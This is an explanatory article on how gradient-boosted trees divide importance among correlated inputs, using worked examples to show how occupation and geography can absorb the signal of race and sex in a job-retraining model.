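# Feature-importance rankings from gradient-boosted trees with correlated inputs: how occupation and geography absorb demographic signal

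## Boosted trees, importance rankings and correlated inputs

Gradient-boosted trees predict an outcome by adding up the results of many small decision trees. Analysts often summarise such a model with an importance ranking, which orders its inputs by how much each contributes. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) trained a boosted-tree model on US job-retraining records to predict which participants would improve on an index of wages and routine work. Of the 22 inputs, a participant's previous occupation ranked first, and race and sex ranked near the bottom. The low ranking of race and sex is odd because, as Jacobs and Canedy stress, both have much to do with who holds which job.

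### Tables, trees and splits

The data for a model of this kind form a table. Each row is a case, such as a patient or a worker. One column holds the outcome and the others hold the inputs. A tutorial from XGBoost, a widely used open-source program for boosted trees, works with the records of 84 arthritis patients. The inputs are treatment, sex and age, and the outcome is whether the patient improved markedly. The first six rows look like this:

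| Treatment | Sex | Age | Marked improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Male | 27 | No |
| Treated | Male | 29 | No |
| Treated | Male | 30 | No |
| Treated | Male | 32 | Yes |
| Treated | Male | 46 | Yes |
| Treated | Male | 58 | Yes |

A decision tree sorts rows into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, then gives every row in a group the same prediction. Each test, such as "is the patient older than 31?", is called a split, and the final groups are called leaves. *Decision Trees*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes the usual way to find a split. The program tries every input and every threshold midway between two neighbouring values, and keeps the split that leaves the outcomes within each new group most alike.

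Treatment and sex can't split these six rows, because all six patients are treated men. Age can split them at five thresholds. The program chooses 31, which separates the three patients with marked improvement from the three without it. A split at 39 would put one patient with marked improvement in the same group as the three without it. The program then repeats the search inside each group from the split at 31 until it meets a stopping rule, such as a maximum depth.

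This search is greedy. It takes the best split available at each point without checking whether a worse one would allow a better tree later, because finding the best possible tree is impractical for all but small problems. The input used for a split therefore gets all the credit for it, even if another input would have done almost as well.

Thresholds make sense for age but not for job titles, which have no natural order. A common remedy is to replace the category column with a column of zeros and ones for each category, so an input with hundreds of categories becomes hundreds of columns.

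### Boosting

A single small tree makes crude predictions. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to what the earlier ones left unexplained. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains that fitting all the trees at once is intractable, so the program leaves the existing trees unchanged and adds a new one. An example with four invented workers and one split per tree shows the arithmetic.

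| Job | Age | Hourly wage | First tree | Error left | Second tree | Sum of trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 25 | $16 | 18 | −2 | −2 | 16 |
| Warehouse | 50 | $20 | 18 | +2 | +2 | 20 |
| Office | 25 | $26 | 28 | −2 | −2 | 26 |
| Office | 50 | $30 | 28 | +2 | +2 | 30 |

The average wage differs by $10 between the two jobs and by $4 between the two ages, so the first tree splits on job and predicts the average wage in each. The second tree predicts the first tree's errors. Those errors average zero within each job, so splitting on job again would not reduce them, and the tree splits on age instead. Any other input that duplicated job would be just as useless at this stage, however strongly it correlated with wages in the original table.

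Real models need many more trees, partly because programs usually shrink each tree's contribution to keep any one from dominating. For a yes-or-no outcome, the trees add up to a score, which the program converts into a probability. Later trees tend to improve the model less. In the arthritis tutorial, the second tree cut the training error by 0.047 and the tenth by 0.007.

Boosted trees were the strongest models for tabular data for about two decades. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that the best tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many other tables, now rank well ahead of them on two broad benchmarks. However, *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 11 models on 142 datasets published in June, found that older methods, including boosted trees, were still ahead on tables of more than 100,000 rows and on tasks where the model must predict for a new group, such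 as a hospital absent from the training data. By November, the largest Kumo model ranked first on eight benchmarks, which included tables of more than a million rows. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with their standard settings on 3,030 datasets and found no overall winner. Boosted trees are therefore still a serious option when accuracy matters, but they are no longer the automatic choice.

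### Accuracy and AUC

A ranking describes a model, so it matters how well the model predicts. Accuracy on the training rows is a poor guide, because a tree can grow complicated enough to reproduce those rows, including their noise, and then do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting. Analysts therefore set some rows aside before training, called held-out data, and test the model on them. These rows come from the same population as the training rows, so a model that does well on them may still predict poorly in another place or decade.

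Accuracy is the share of held-out records for which the model predicts the right outcome. The retraining model was right on 72% of 45,994 held-out records. Predicting a positive outcome for every record would have been right 60% of the time, since 27,715 of them had one. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, the probability above which a prediction counts as a "yes".

AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Google's *Classification* uses the example of a spam filter. With an AUC of 1, the filter always scores a random spam message above a random legitimate one, and with an AUC of 0.5 it does no better than a coin flip. The retraining model's AUC was 0.791, so given one participant who improved and one who did not, it would put them in the right order about 79 times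 in 100.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability by 100 would not change it. Their example model, which separates malignant from benign ovarian tumours, has an AUC of 0.91, but they hold that no AUC value by itself makes a model "useful". An AUC of 0.79 leaves a good deal unpredicted, which matters more for reading an importance ranking, because the ranking covers only the inputs' contributions to what the model does predict.

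### What goes into an importance ranking

Three scores are in common use, and the retraining study reports all of them.

- Gain credits an input with the reduction in training loss (the model's error on its training rows) from the splits on that input.
- Permutation importance, as scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* defines it, is the loss of performance in a finished model when an analyst shuffles one input's values across the rows.
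- A SHAP value is an input's share of one prediction under the Shapley rule, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players, and analysts rank inputs by the average of the absolute values.

People want such rankings for different purposes. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list discovering knowledge, debugging a model, justifying its predictions and improving it. Some of these uses can tolerate errors in the ranking. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) takes the 25 inputs with the highest SHAP scores and trims them to 20 for a simpler credit model, dropping the lower-ranked of two highly correlated inputs unless it is in the top ten. If the ranking puts one of two near-duplicates too low, the simpler model loses little. Such errors matter more when the purpose is discovering knowledge. A low rank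 for sex may be misread as a finding about the labour market if sex ranks low only because a near-duplicate input received much of the importance.

### Correlation and association between inputs

Two inputs are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other. For numbers such as age and years of experience, the usual measure is a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when high values of one go with high values of the other. It does not serve for categories such as job. Take 300 invented workers:

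| Job | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80 | 20 |
| Receptionist | 80 | 20 |
| Truck driver | 20 | 80 |

Job and sex are clearly related here. Guessing "woman" for every worker is right 60% of the time, and guessing from the worker's job can be right 80% of the time. But to compute a correlation coefficient, an analyst must first turn the jobs into numbers. If nurses are 1, receptionists 2 and drivers 3, with men coded as 1 and women as 0, the coefficient is 0.5. Swapping the numbers for receptionists and drivers makes it exactly zero for the same workers.

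Measures of association for categories use the counts instead. If job and sex were unrelated, each job in this table would have 60 women and 40 men. The chi-squared statistic takes the gap between each actual count and the expected one, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. Here it comes to 100. Because chi-squared grows with the number of people, analysts often rescale it to run from 0 to 1. One rescaled version, Cramér's V, is 0.58 for this table whatever the order of the jobs.

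Chi-squared also tends to grow with the number of categories. The XGBoost tutorial uses it to compare three versions of age as predictors of patients' improvement, and gets 35.5 for exact age, 8.3 for ten-year groups and 2.4 for a split into young and old. The tutorial treats a higher figure as a stronger link, but the patients have 36 different ages, and chance alone would produce a figure of about 35 with that many categories.

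The same tutorial shows how correlation can distort a ranking. Its model had exact age as an input, along with columns for ten-year age groups and for young against old. Exact age took 62% of the gain, treatment 29% and sex 5%, while all the age-group columns together took about 4%. Someone who looked only at the age-group scores would conclude that age group hardly mattered, even though those columns carry information about age, the top-ranked input. This does little harm to the predictions, since the model can use any one of several overlapping inputs, but it makes the scores easy to misread. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes the general pattern for SHAP rankings of boosted trees, in which importance gathers on an arbitrary part of a correlated group, typically the inputs that the early splits happened to use.

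Overlap can also involve more than two variables. Occupation and place together may reveal more about a person's race than either does alone, and a table of pairwise correlations would miss this.

### Three readings of a low rank

The simplest interpretation of the retraining result is that race and sex carry no information about who improves. If so, they would rank low in any model of these outcomes, regardless of its other inputs.

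Jacobs and Canedy instead argue that occupation and the local workforce board, the body that runs the programme in each area, have "effectively absorbed" the inequalities that race and sex would otherwise show. Absorption here means that an input is related to the outcome when taken by itself but gets little credit because correlated inputs carry the same information. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* shows an extreme case on breast-cancer data, using a random forest, a relative of boosting in which the trees are independent of one another. The model is right about 97% of the time on held-out data, but permutation importance makes every input look unimportant because the others make up for the lost information when one is shuffled. The ranking alone cannot show whether this happened to race and sex.

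The choice of importance score may also distort the ranking. According to the scikit-learn documentation, scores computed from a tree's splits are "strongly biased" towards inputs with many distinct values and against those with few categories. Gain is one such score. The retraining records contain 582 codes for previous occupation, but only eight categories for race and ethnicity and three for sex, so occupation gives the trees far more places to split and more chances to fit random patterns in the training rows. Permutation importance on held-out data does not have this bias, but correlated inputs distort it in the breast-cancer example.

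These readings can all be partly true, in different proportions for race and for sex. If occupation and place absorb the signal from race and sex, then race and sex should gain credit when an analyst retrains the model without occupation and place. If race and sex carry no information, they should stay at the bottom of the ranking. If the score favors inputs with many distinct values, a column of random codes with hundreds of values should collect more gain than one with three.

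## What it means for a variable to be relevant

A claim that sex carries no information about who improves could mean that men and women improve equally often, or that men and women with the same job in the same place do. Either can be true without the other, as a small invented population shows.

### Two occupations

A retraining programme takes in 1,000 men, 80% of them from job A, and 1,000 women, 80% of them from job B. People from job A succeed 70% of the time and people from job B 40% of the time, whatever their sex.

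| | Job A | Job B | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 560 of 800 (70%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) |
| Women | 140 of 200 (70%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |

Men succeed 18 percentage points more often than women, so sex has a marginal association with success. A marginal association is a relation between an input X and the outcome Y that ignores every other input. It exists when P(Y = y | X = x) differs from P(Y = y) for some values x and y. Here the probability of success is 64% for men and 55% for the whole population.

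Within each job, men and women succeed at the same rate. Knowing a person's sex therefore doesn't help predict their success once their job is known, so sex has no conditional association with success given job. Job has both marginal and conditional associations with success, because people from job A do better overall, among men, and among women.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease. The doctor needs marginal associations to learn which biomarkers are related to the disease, and conditional associations to learn which tests the clinic could drop without making its predictions worse. Ewald and colleagues argue that no importance score can answer both questions at once.

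*xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for importance scores, notes that conditional association is also the harder of the two to estimate. In the invented population, the comparison within jobs depends on just 200 women in job A and 200 men in job B. With hundreds of occupations, some would have very few women or very few men.

### Strong and weak relevance

*Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) sorts inputs into three classes. Let X be an input, Y the outcome and S all the other inputs.

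- X is strongly relevant if P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) ≠ P(Y = y | S = s) for some values x, y and s, where x and s can occur together.
- X is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but the same inequality holds for some subset of the other inputs in place of S. The subset may be empty.
- X is irrelevant if it is neither.

In the two-occupation example, job is strongly relevant. Sex is only weakly relevant, because learning that a person is a man raises the probability of success from 55% to 64% when S is empty, but sex changes no probability once S includes job. A coin flip recorded for each participant would be irrelevant, since it changes no probability under any subset.

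An importance ranking might well put sex and the coin flip side by side at the bottom. An analyst can tell them apart by deleting the job column, which makes sex strongly relevant and leaves the coin flip irrelevant. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (2020) defines a weakly relevant input as one that becomes strongly relevant when other inputs are removed. A fully absorbed input fits this definition, so calling it irrelevant is a mistake.

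One subset of the other inputs is enough to show that an input is relevant, but showing that it is irrelevant requires accounting for every subset. The model for the retraining records has 22 inputs, so there are 2²¹ subsets, or about 2.1 million, for each input. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) proves that finding all the relevant inputs is intractable in general.

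They also proved that the best possible classifier uses only strongly relevant inputs under fairly mild conditions, mainly that every combination of input values can occur. In a simulation with ten inputs, five of them weakly relevant, a classifier trained on only the other five did better than one trained on all ten. So ignoring sex in the two-occupation example doesn't make the model's predictions worse, even though its ranking hides an 18-point gap.

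### When some of the gap remains

In a variant of the example, men do four points better than women within each job.

| | Job A | Job B | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 72% | 42% | 66% |
| Women | 68% | 38% | 44% |

The overall gap is now 22 points, and sex and job are both strongly relevant. Kohavi and John's classes don't measure how much an input adds, so they don't show that job accounts for most of the gap.

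*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), a doctoral thesis, handles this with mutual information, which is the average amount by which knowing an input reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin flip. An input is partially redundant when another input reduces the information it adds without eliminating it. For the variant, the figures are:

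| | Information about success, alone | Information added once the other input is known |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 0.078 bits | 0.043 bits |
| Sex | 0.036 bits | 0.001 bits |

Within each job, the gap between men and women falls from 22 points to 4, but the information sex provides falls to about 2% of its original amount, largely because information shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. A four-point disadvantage in every job may matter a good deal to the women in those jobs, even though knowing a person's sex then improves predictions very little.

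Job and sex each lose the same 0.035 bits, and the thesis shows that such losses are always equal, so the overlap belongs equally to both. Job seems to absorb sex because it has more information left over. How a particular model divides the overlap between them depends on how the model was built.

Kohavi and John describe a strongly relevant input as one that "cannot be removed without loss of prediction accuracy". Nilsson and colleagues found a counterexample to this description, and the variant is another. For both sexes, the best yes-or-no guess is success in job A and failure in job B, which is right 66.2% of the time with or without sex as an input. Including sex improves only the predicted probabilities. An importance score based on accuracy could thus be exactly zero for sex even though sex is strongly relevant.

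### Duplicates and finer versions of an input

Whether a variable is strongly relevant depends on which other columns are in the table. If the records hold job twice, once as a title and once as a code, neither column is strongly relevant, because both contain the same information. Job then has the same label as sex in the original example, even though deleting both job columns would ruin the predictions and deleting sex would not affect them.

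The same happens when an analyst encodes a category as columns of zeros and ones. Kohavi and John point out that the value of any one column can be worked out from the others. If an analyst encoded 582 occupations this way, no single column would be strongly relevant, even if occupation as a whole were the best predictor in the data.

Inputs that are very similar but not identical can each add information. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, show that two noisy measurements of the same thing can predict better together than either does alone, because averaging them cancels some of the noise. They also construct highly correlated inputs that complement each other. A worker's wages this year and last year, for example, correlate closely, but detecting a raise requires both.

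Redundancy can also be one-way. Each local workforce board lies within one state, so the board determines the state but not vice versa. State can therefore be at most weakly relevant. The same is true of the eight board-level statistics in the retraining model, such as unemployment and median income, because board and programme year together determine them. Those statistics ranked between 11th and 22nd of the 22 inputs, and Jacobs and Canedy say this is because the geographic identifiers "swallow" the statistics' variance.

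But state ranked fifth. An input that adds nothing in principle can still rank high, perhaps in this case because one split on state replaces many splits on boards. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) gives a more extreme example. Four yes-or-no inputs fully determine the outcome, and a fifth agrees with the outcome 75% of the time. The fifth input is only weakly relevant, yet three standard tree programs all split on it first, so weakly relevant inputs can rank low but don't always.

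### Combinations and reversals

Some inputs matter only in combination. Suppose equal numbers of participants come from jobs A and B. Half of each group takes a course designed for job A, and half takes one designed for job B. Participants succeed if the course matches their job and fail otherwise. Neither course nor job alone predicts success, but together they predict every result. Both are therefore strongly relevant, even though neither has a marginal association with success. Ewald and colleagues use the same structure, known as exclusive or, to show that conditional association does not imply marginal association.

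Every fully absorbed input is weakly relevant, but a weakly relevant input has not necessarily been absorbed. If the table also held a copy of the course column, each copy would become weakly relevant, but nothing would have been absorbed in the sense used here, because course had no marginal association to begin with. *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search* (2017) warns that weak relevance can come from correlation or from synergy.

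An association can also change sign, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose men still succeed 70% of the time in job A and 40% in job B, while women succeed 75% and 45% of the time. Women do better in both jobs, but only 51% of them succeed overall, against 64% of men, because most women come from job B. The usual importance rankings show the size of a contribution but not its direction, so an analyst who added job to the model might see the score for sex fall and conclude that job had absorbed men's advantage, when the advantage had actually switched to women.

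If women's rate were 18 percentage points higher than men's in each job, the overall rates would both be 64%. Sex would then have no marginal association with the outcome, and adding job to the model would increase the importance assigned to sex.

### Direct effects and effects through job

Everything so far concerns prediction, but different causes can produce the same data. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the total effect of X on Y through the outcomes that would follow if someone set X from outside, as an experimenter does by assigning treatments at random. The direct effect is the change in Y when X changes but the variables on the way from X to Y, called mediators, stay fixed. The part of the effect that passes through mediators is indirect.

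Suppose that in the two-occupation example sex influences which job people get, job influences success, and there are no hidden confounders. Job is then a mediator. The total effect of sex on success is 18 points and the direct effect is zero, so sex affects success only through job.

In the variant, the total effect is 22 points. If women kept their jobs but had men's success rates within each job, their overall rate would rise from 44% to 48%, a direct effect of 4 points. If they kept their own success rates but had men's mix of jobs, it would rise to 62%, an indirect effect of 18 points. The two effects add up to the total because the gap between men's and women's success rates is the same in both jobs. When the gap differs between jobs, the direct effect depends on the mix of jobs used for the comparison.

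Which effect matters depends on the question. Pearl quotes an American court ruling on employment discrimination, in which the test is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex and "everything else had been the same". That test concerns the direct effect. Someone who wants to know whether women leave the programme as well off as men needs the total effect, and a model that includes job is poorly suited to estimating it.

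A variable can also be weakly relevant without having an effect that runs through the other inputs. The thesis on random forests discusses Down's syndrome, which is more common among later-born children. Much of this pattern comes from the mother's age. A fifth child of a 30-year-old has a lower risk than a first child of a 40-year-old. The mother's age is a confounder because it affects both birth order and risk. If birth order had no effect of its own, it would be weakly relevant when the mother's age is also an input, just as sex is when job is an input. But the total effect of birth order would be zero, whereas the total effect of sex is 18 points.

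Predictions alone can't distinguish these cases. *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (Khan, Saarela and Kustra, 2025) connects a shuffling score to causal effects, but only under two assumptions. The other inputs must account for every common cause of the input and the outcome, and every value of the input must occur at every combination of the others. A job held only by men would violate the second assumption because it has no women to compare them with.

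### What a claim of absorption requires

Three things have to be true before it makes sense to say that other inputs have absorbed a variable.

1. The variable has a marginal association with the outcome. Otherwise there is nothing to absorb, as with the coin flip. A plain table of success rates by group is enough to check this.
2. The variable has an association with the other inputs, taken together and not just one at a time.
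3. The variable gets less credit when those inputs are in the model than when they are not. If its score is equally low in both cases, a biased score may be the reason.

Even then, an analyst should check the direction of the association within groups, because a reversal can meet all three conditions.

Jacobs and Canedy claim more about age than their evidence supports. They suggest that employment status at entry "effectively absorbs" the disadvantage of older workers, because the share of participants who are unemployed rises from roughly 79% at age 20 to nearly 89% near retirement. This shows that the two inputs are associated, but not that age loses importance when employment status enters the model. In their own ranking, age is seventh, above employment status at tenth.

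## How boosted trees divide credit between correlated inputs

In the two-occupation example, men succeed 18 percentage points more often than women. Yet a boosted model trained on both job and sex assigns all the importance to job because of how the algorithm calculates which splits to make.

### How XGBoost scores a split

Before building each tree, XGBoost computes two numbers for every row. The first, g, is the slope of the loss at the current prediction, or how fast the loss changes as the prediction rises. The second, h, is how fast that slope changes. For squared-error loss, g is 2 × (prediction − outcome) and h is always 2.

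Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper that introduced the program, give this formula for the gain from splitting a group of rows in two:

Gain = ½ [ Gₗ²/(Hₗ + λ) + Gᵣ²/(Hᵣ + λ) − (Gₗ + Gᵣ)²/(Hₗ + Hᵣ + λ) ] − γ

- Gₗ and Gᵣ are the sums of g over the rows in the left and right groups.
- Hₗ and Hᵣ are the sums of h over the same rows.
- λ is a penalty on large leaf values. It matters most in small groups, where H is small.
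- γ is a fixed charge for adding a leaf. A split that improves the fit by less than γ is not worth making.

The first two fractions are the scores for the new groups and the third is the score for the group that was split, so the bracket measures how much better two separate predictions fit than one. With squared error and both penalties at zero, the gain equals the drop in total squared error on the training rows. XGBoost sets λ to 1 and γ to 0 by default, which gives almost the same gain as zero penalties when groups contain hundreds of people.

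In each round, the program grows a tree from the splits with the highest gain and gives each leaf the value −G/(H + λ), which fits that leaf's rows best. It then multiplies the leaf values by the learning rate, 0.3 by default, and adds them to the predictions. It recalculates g and h from the updated predictions before growing the next tree.

### Why job beats sex in every round

All 2,000 people start with the same prediction, the average success rate of 0.55. In job A, 700 of 1,000 people succeed, so g is −0.9 for 700 people and 1.1 for the other 300, and G is −300. With both penalties at zero, the two possible first splits score as follows:

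| Split | G in the two groups | H in each group | Gain | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | −300 and 300 | 2,000 | 45 | 0.0225 |
| Sex | −180 and 180 | 2,000 | 16.2 | 0.0081 |

The variance of the outcome is 0.2475. Splitting on job removes about 9% of it and splitting on sex removes about 3%, so the program splits on job.

Sex earns no credit further down the tree either, because splitting on it within job A or job B yields zero gain. In job A, the 800 men have a G of −240 and the 200 women a G of −60, so the gain from separating them is ½ [240²/1,600 + 60²/400 − 300²/2,000] = ½ [36 + 9 − 45] = 0.

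Shrinkage might seem to give sex another chance, because it leaves part of the signal for later trees. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first tree moves the prediction only to 0.595 for job A and 0.505 for job B, so 70% of the gap between the jobs remains. But 70% of the gap between men and women remains too, because that gap comes entirely from job. Both gains shrink by the same factor, 0.7² or 0.49:

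| Round | Gain per person from job | Gain per person from sex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0225 | 0.0081 |
| 2 | 0.0110 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 0.0054 | 0.0019 |
| 4 | 0.0026 | 0.0010 |

The correlation between job and sex is 0.6, so the gain from sex is always 36% (0.6 squared) of the gain from job. As a result, no tree makes its first split on sex.

An input whose gain was much closer to that of the chosen input would also get no credit. Suppose the records held a second copy of the job column with 5% of the entries in each job wrong. The copy's correlation with the correct column would be 0.9, and its gain would be 81% as large in every round. The model would still split on the correct column every time, and the copy would add nothing after that split.

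These figures are for the whole population. In a sample, men and women with the same job would differ slightly by chance, so splits on sex would produce a little gain by fitting noise.

The result changes in the variant where men do four points better within each job. If each tree has only one split and the learning rate is 0.3, the first five trees split on job and the sixth splits on sex. Each split on job reduces job's remaining signal by 30% but leaves the part of the gap between men and women that job doesn't explain. The gain from the first split on sex is only about 3% of the gain from the first split on job.

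### When two inputs are nearly equal

Job wins in the example because it carries more information about success than sex does, and with enough data it would win in any other sample from the same population. Which input wins is much less predictable when the two are about equally informative.

Exact duplicates, the extreme case of correlation, have equal gains in every round, so the credit depends on how the program breaks ties. If it replaces its best split only when it finds one with a higher gain, it will always choose the duplicate that comes first in the table. XGBoost's tutorial on the arthritis data says all the importance should go to one of the two duplicates, though it adds that "reality is not always that simple".

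In a competition to predict how 4,242 American households would fare, Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2018) used a boosted-tree model with 24,864 inputs, mostly survey answers. Their paper, *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge*, warned that importance was "nearly impossible to interpret" for correlated inputs, because the algorithm would use only one of them.

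When inputs are similar but not identical, the model usually uses several of them unevenly. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* suggests that the imbalance begins when small chance differences in the training data decide which input gets the first split. That split removes part of the shared signal from the errors, and what remains slightly favors the input already used, so later trees tend to choose it again.

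To test this, the paper built groups of five equally important inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.9. In a single boosted model, the top input's share of its group's importance kept growing as the model added trees. The share stayed flat when the paper averaged the scores of many independently trained models with the same total number of trees. These results, averaged over 50 repetitions, are good evidence that sequential training makes the imbalance worse.

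They are weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, which fails in a simple case. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs, A and B, contribute equally to the outcome, have a correlation of 0.9, and are each "yes" for half the rows. If the first tree splits only on A, with a learning rate of 0.3, it leaves 70% of the outcome gap between A's two groups and 73% of the gap between B's, because B's groups differ less in A. The second tree would therefore split on B, and the two inputs would share the later trees roughly equally. The growing imbalance in the experiment must depend on something this case lacks, perhaps numeric inputs with many possible thresholds or trees with more than one split.

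### How uneven the splits are

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, try to predict the size of the imbalance by counting splits, assuming that importance is proportional to the count. Let ρ be the correlation between two equally useful inputs, and let the first tree split on one of them. That input leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the other's variance unexplained. They assume that splits are then divided between the two inputs in the ratio 1 to 1 − ρ². Over T trees with one main split each, the first input gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the other gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²), so the predicted ratio of their importance is 1/(1 − ρ²).

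At a correlation of 0.9, the first input should get about 84 splits out of 100 and the other 16, a ratio of 5.26. As the correlation approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit.

The researchers compared this formula with XGBoost models of 100 trees, trained on 2,000 rows with ten inputs in two correlated groups of five. They repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds.

| Maximum depth of each tree | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
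|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one split) | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts an imbalance two to four times as large as the measured one, and several of its assumptions fail.

The formula assumes that a split captures all the signal in an input, but a single yes-or-no split on a normally distributed input can capture at most 2/π of its variance, or about 64%. Caraker and colleagues therefore replace ρ² with αρ², where α is the share captured. An α of 0.60 fits the one-split trees best and gives a ratio of about 1.95 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured 1.99.

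The assumption of one main split per tree does not hold for larger trees. A tree of depth 3 can have seven splits, and those below the first often use other inputs from the same group, which evens out the counts. At depth 10, the ratio is 2.23 even when the correlation is just 0.3, so most of the imbalance must have another source. The paper's explanation is that deep trees overfit the signal of the input they split on first.

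The formula also assumes that each tree's choice is roughly independent of the earlier ones. According to the paper, this is reasonable only when the learning rate is small, but these experiments used a learning rate of 1, the highest XGBoost allows. Finally, in the model, the first input keeps its full signal however often the trees split on it, whereas boosting removes the signal each tree has fitted.

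The paper describes the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and its main result, a theorem about the limits of rankings, does not depend on it. The measurements are more useful. Among inputs that deserve equal credit, one typically got between 1.2 and 2.5 times as many splits as another. That difference could easily reorder neighbours in a ranking, but it could hardly move an input from the top to the bottom. In the two-occupation example, by contrast, job gets all the splits and sex gets none, even though their correlation is only 0.6. A large gap in splits between two correlated inputs is therefore more likely to reflect a difference in what they add to the predictions than luck in the early trees.

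### Column sampling and random forests

An analyst can force a model to use weaker inputs by withholding some of the inputs at random during training. XGBoost can sample the available inputs anew for each tree, each level of a tree or each split. The sampling rates multiply, so with 64 inputs and a rate of one half for all three, eight inputs are available at each split. All three kinds of sampling are off by default.

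Suppose that in the two-occupation example the first tree can use only sex and the second only job, with no shrinkage. The first tree gains 0.0081 per person by splitting on sex, and the second gains 0.0092 by splitting on job. Together, the two trees overpredict men's success by 5.8 percentage points on average, because they count part of the effect of job twice. If the third tree can use only sex, it will split on sex again to correct this, and sex will get credit for that split too. Sex now has a substantial score, even though the population is the same and sex still adds nothing once job is known.

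When inputs are nearly interchangeable, column sampling lets each one appear in some trees without the others. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, this weakens but does not eliminate the advantage of the first input chosen.

Random forests differ more fundamentally, because their trees are independent. In an example from XGBoost's tutorial, two inputs are perfectly correlated and each tree uses one or the other at random, so each input appears in about half the trees and gets about half the credit. The tutorial describes this as a drawback, because it makes the shared information look less important than it is. With ten copies of the best input, each would get about a tenth of the credit, and all ten could rank below a much weaker input with no copies.

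Growing trees independently evens out the credit between near-equal inputs, but it would give sex no credit if both columns were available at every split, because every tree would split on job first. Sex gets credit in a random forest because forests usually also sample columns at each split. Suppose a forest draws one of the two inputs at random for each split, and each tree grows until it has used both. Half the trees then split on sex first, which gains 0.0081 per person and leaves 0.0144 for job. The other half split on job first, which gains the full 0.0225 and leaves nothing for sex. On average, sex gets 18% of the gain in the forest, compared with none in a boosted model without column sampling.

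How much credit an input receives depends partly on the method's design. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each input, share the signal of highly correlated inputs evenly, according to *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025). The paper notes that other models of the same general type may be designed to give all the importance to one input.

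CART, the 1984 method on which most later tree programs build, offered an early answer to the problem. For each split, it also looks for surrogate splits, which use other inputs to send most rows the same way. Surrogates stand in when a value is missing, but they can also receive credit. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2019) gives an example with 146 prostate-cancer patients. The first split uses the tumour's grade, and a split on another grading scale, the Gleason score, sends 126 of the patients the same way. Sending everyone to the larger group would match the grade split for 85 patients, so the surrogate gains 41 of the remaining 61, an adjusted agreement of 0.67. The Gleason score then gets 67% of the credit that grade gets for that split. In the two-occupation example, sex would agree with the split on job for 1,600 of the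 2,000 people, an adjusted agreement of 0.6, and would receive 0.0135. This makes the masked variable visible, but the credit is more than the 0.0081 that sex could gain by itself. XGBoost has no surrogate splits, since it handles missing values by learning which side of each split to send them to.

### Why inputs with many categories collect extra gain

An input with two categories can be split in only one way. Four categories can be split into two groups in seven ways, and k categories in 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 524,287 for 20 categories. The more splits the program tries, the better the best one will look on the training rows by chance alone.

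Suppose each of the 2,000 people in the two-occupation example also gets a random code from 1 to 100. A single split that separates the codes whose holders happened to do well from those whose holders did badly would reduce the squared error on the training rows by about 16. Splitting on sex reduces it by 16.2, and splitting on a random yes-or-no column would reduce it by only about 0.25.

With a larger table of 20,000 people, sex would reduce the squared error by 162, while the random codes would still reduce it by only about 16. Chance gain is therefore a bigger problem in small tables and in the deeper parts of a tree, where the groups are small even if the table is large.

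In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) trained random forests on simulated tables of 120 rows. One input was numeric, and the other four had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first test, none of the inputs was related to the outcome. Across 1,000 simulations, the forest's equivalent of gain was still strongly biased toward the numeric input and those with many categories.

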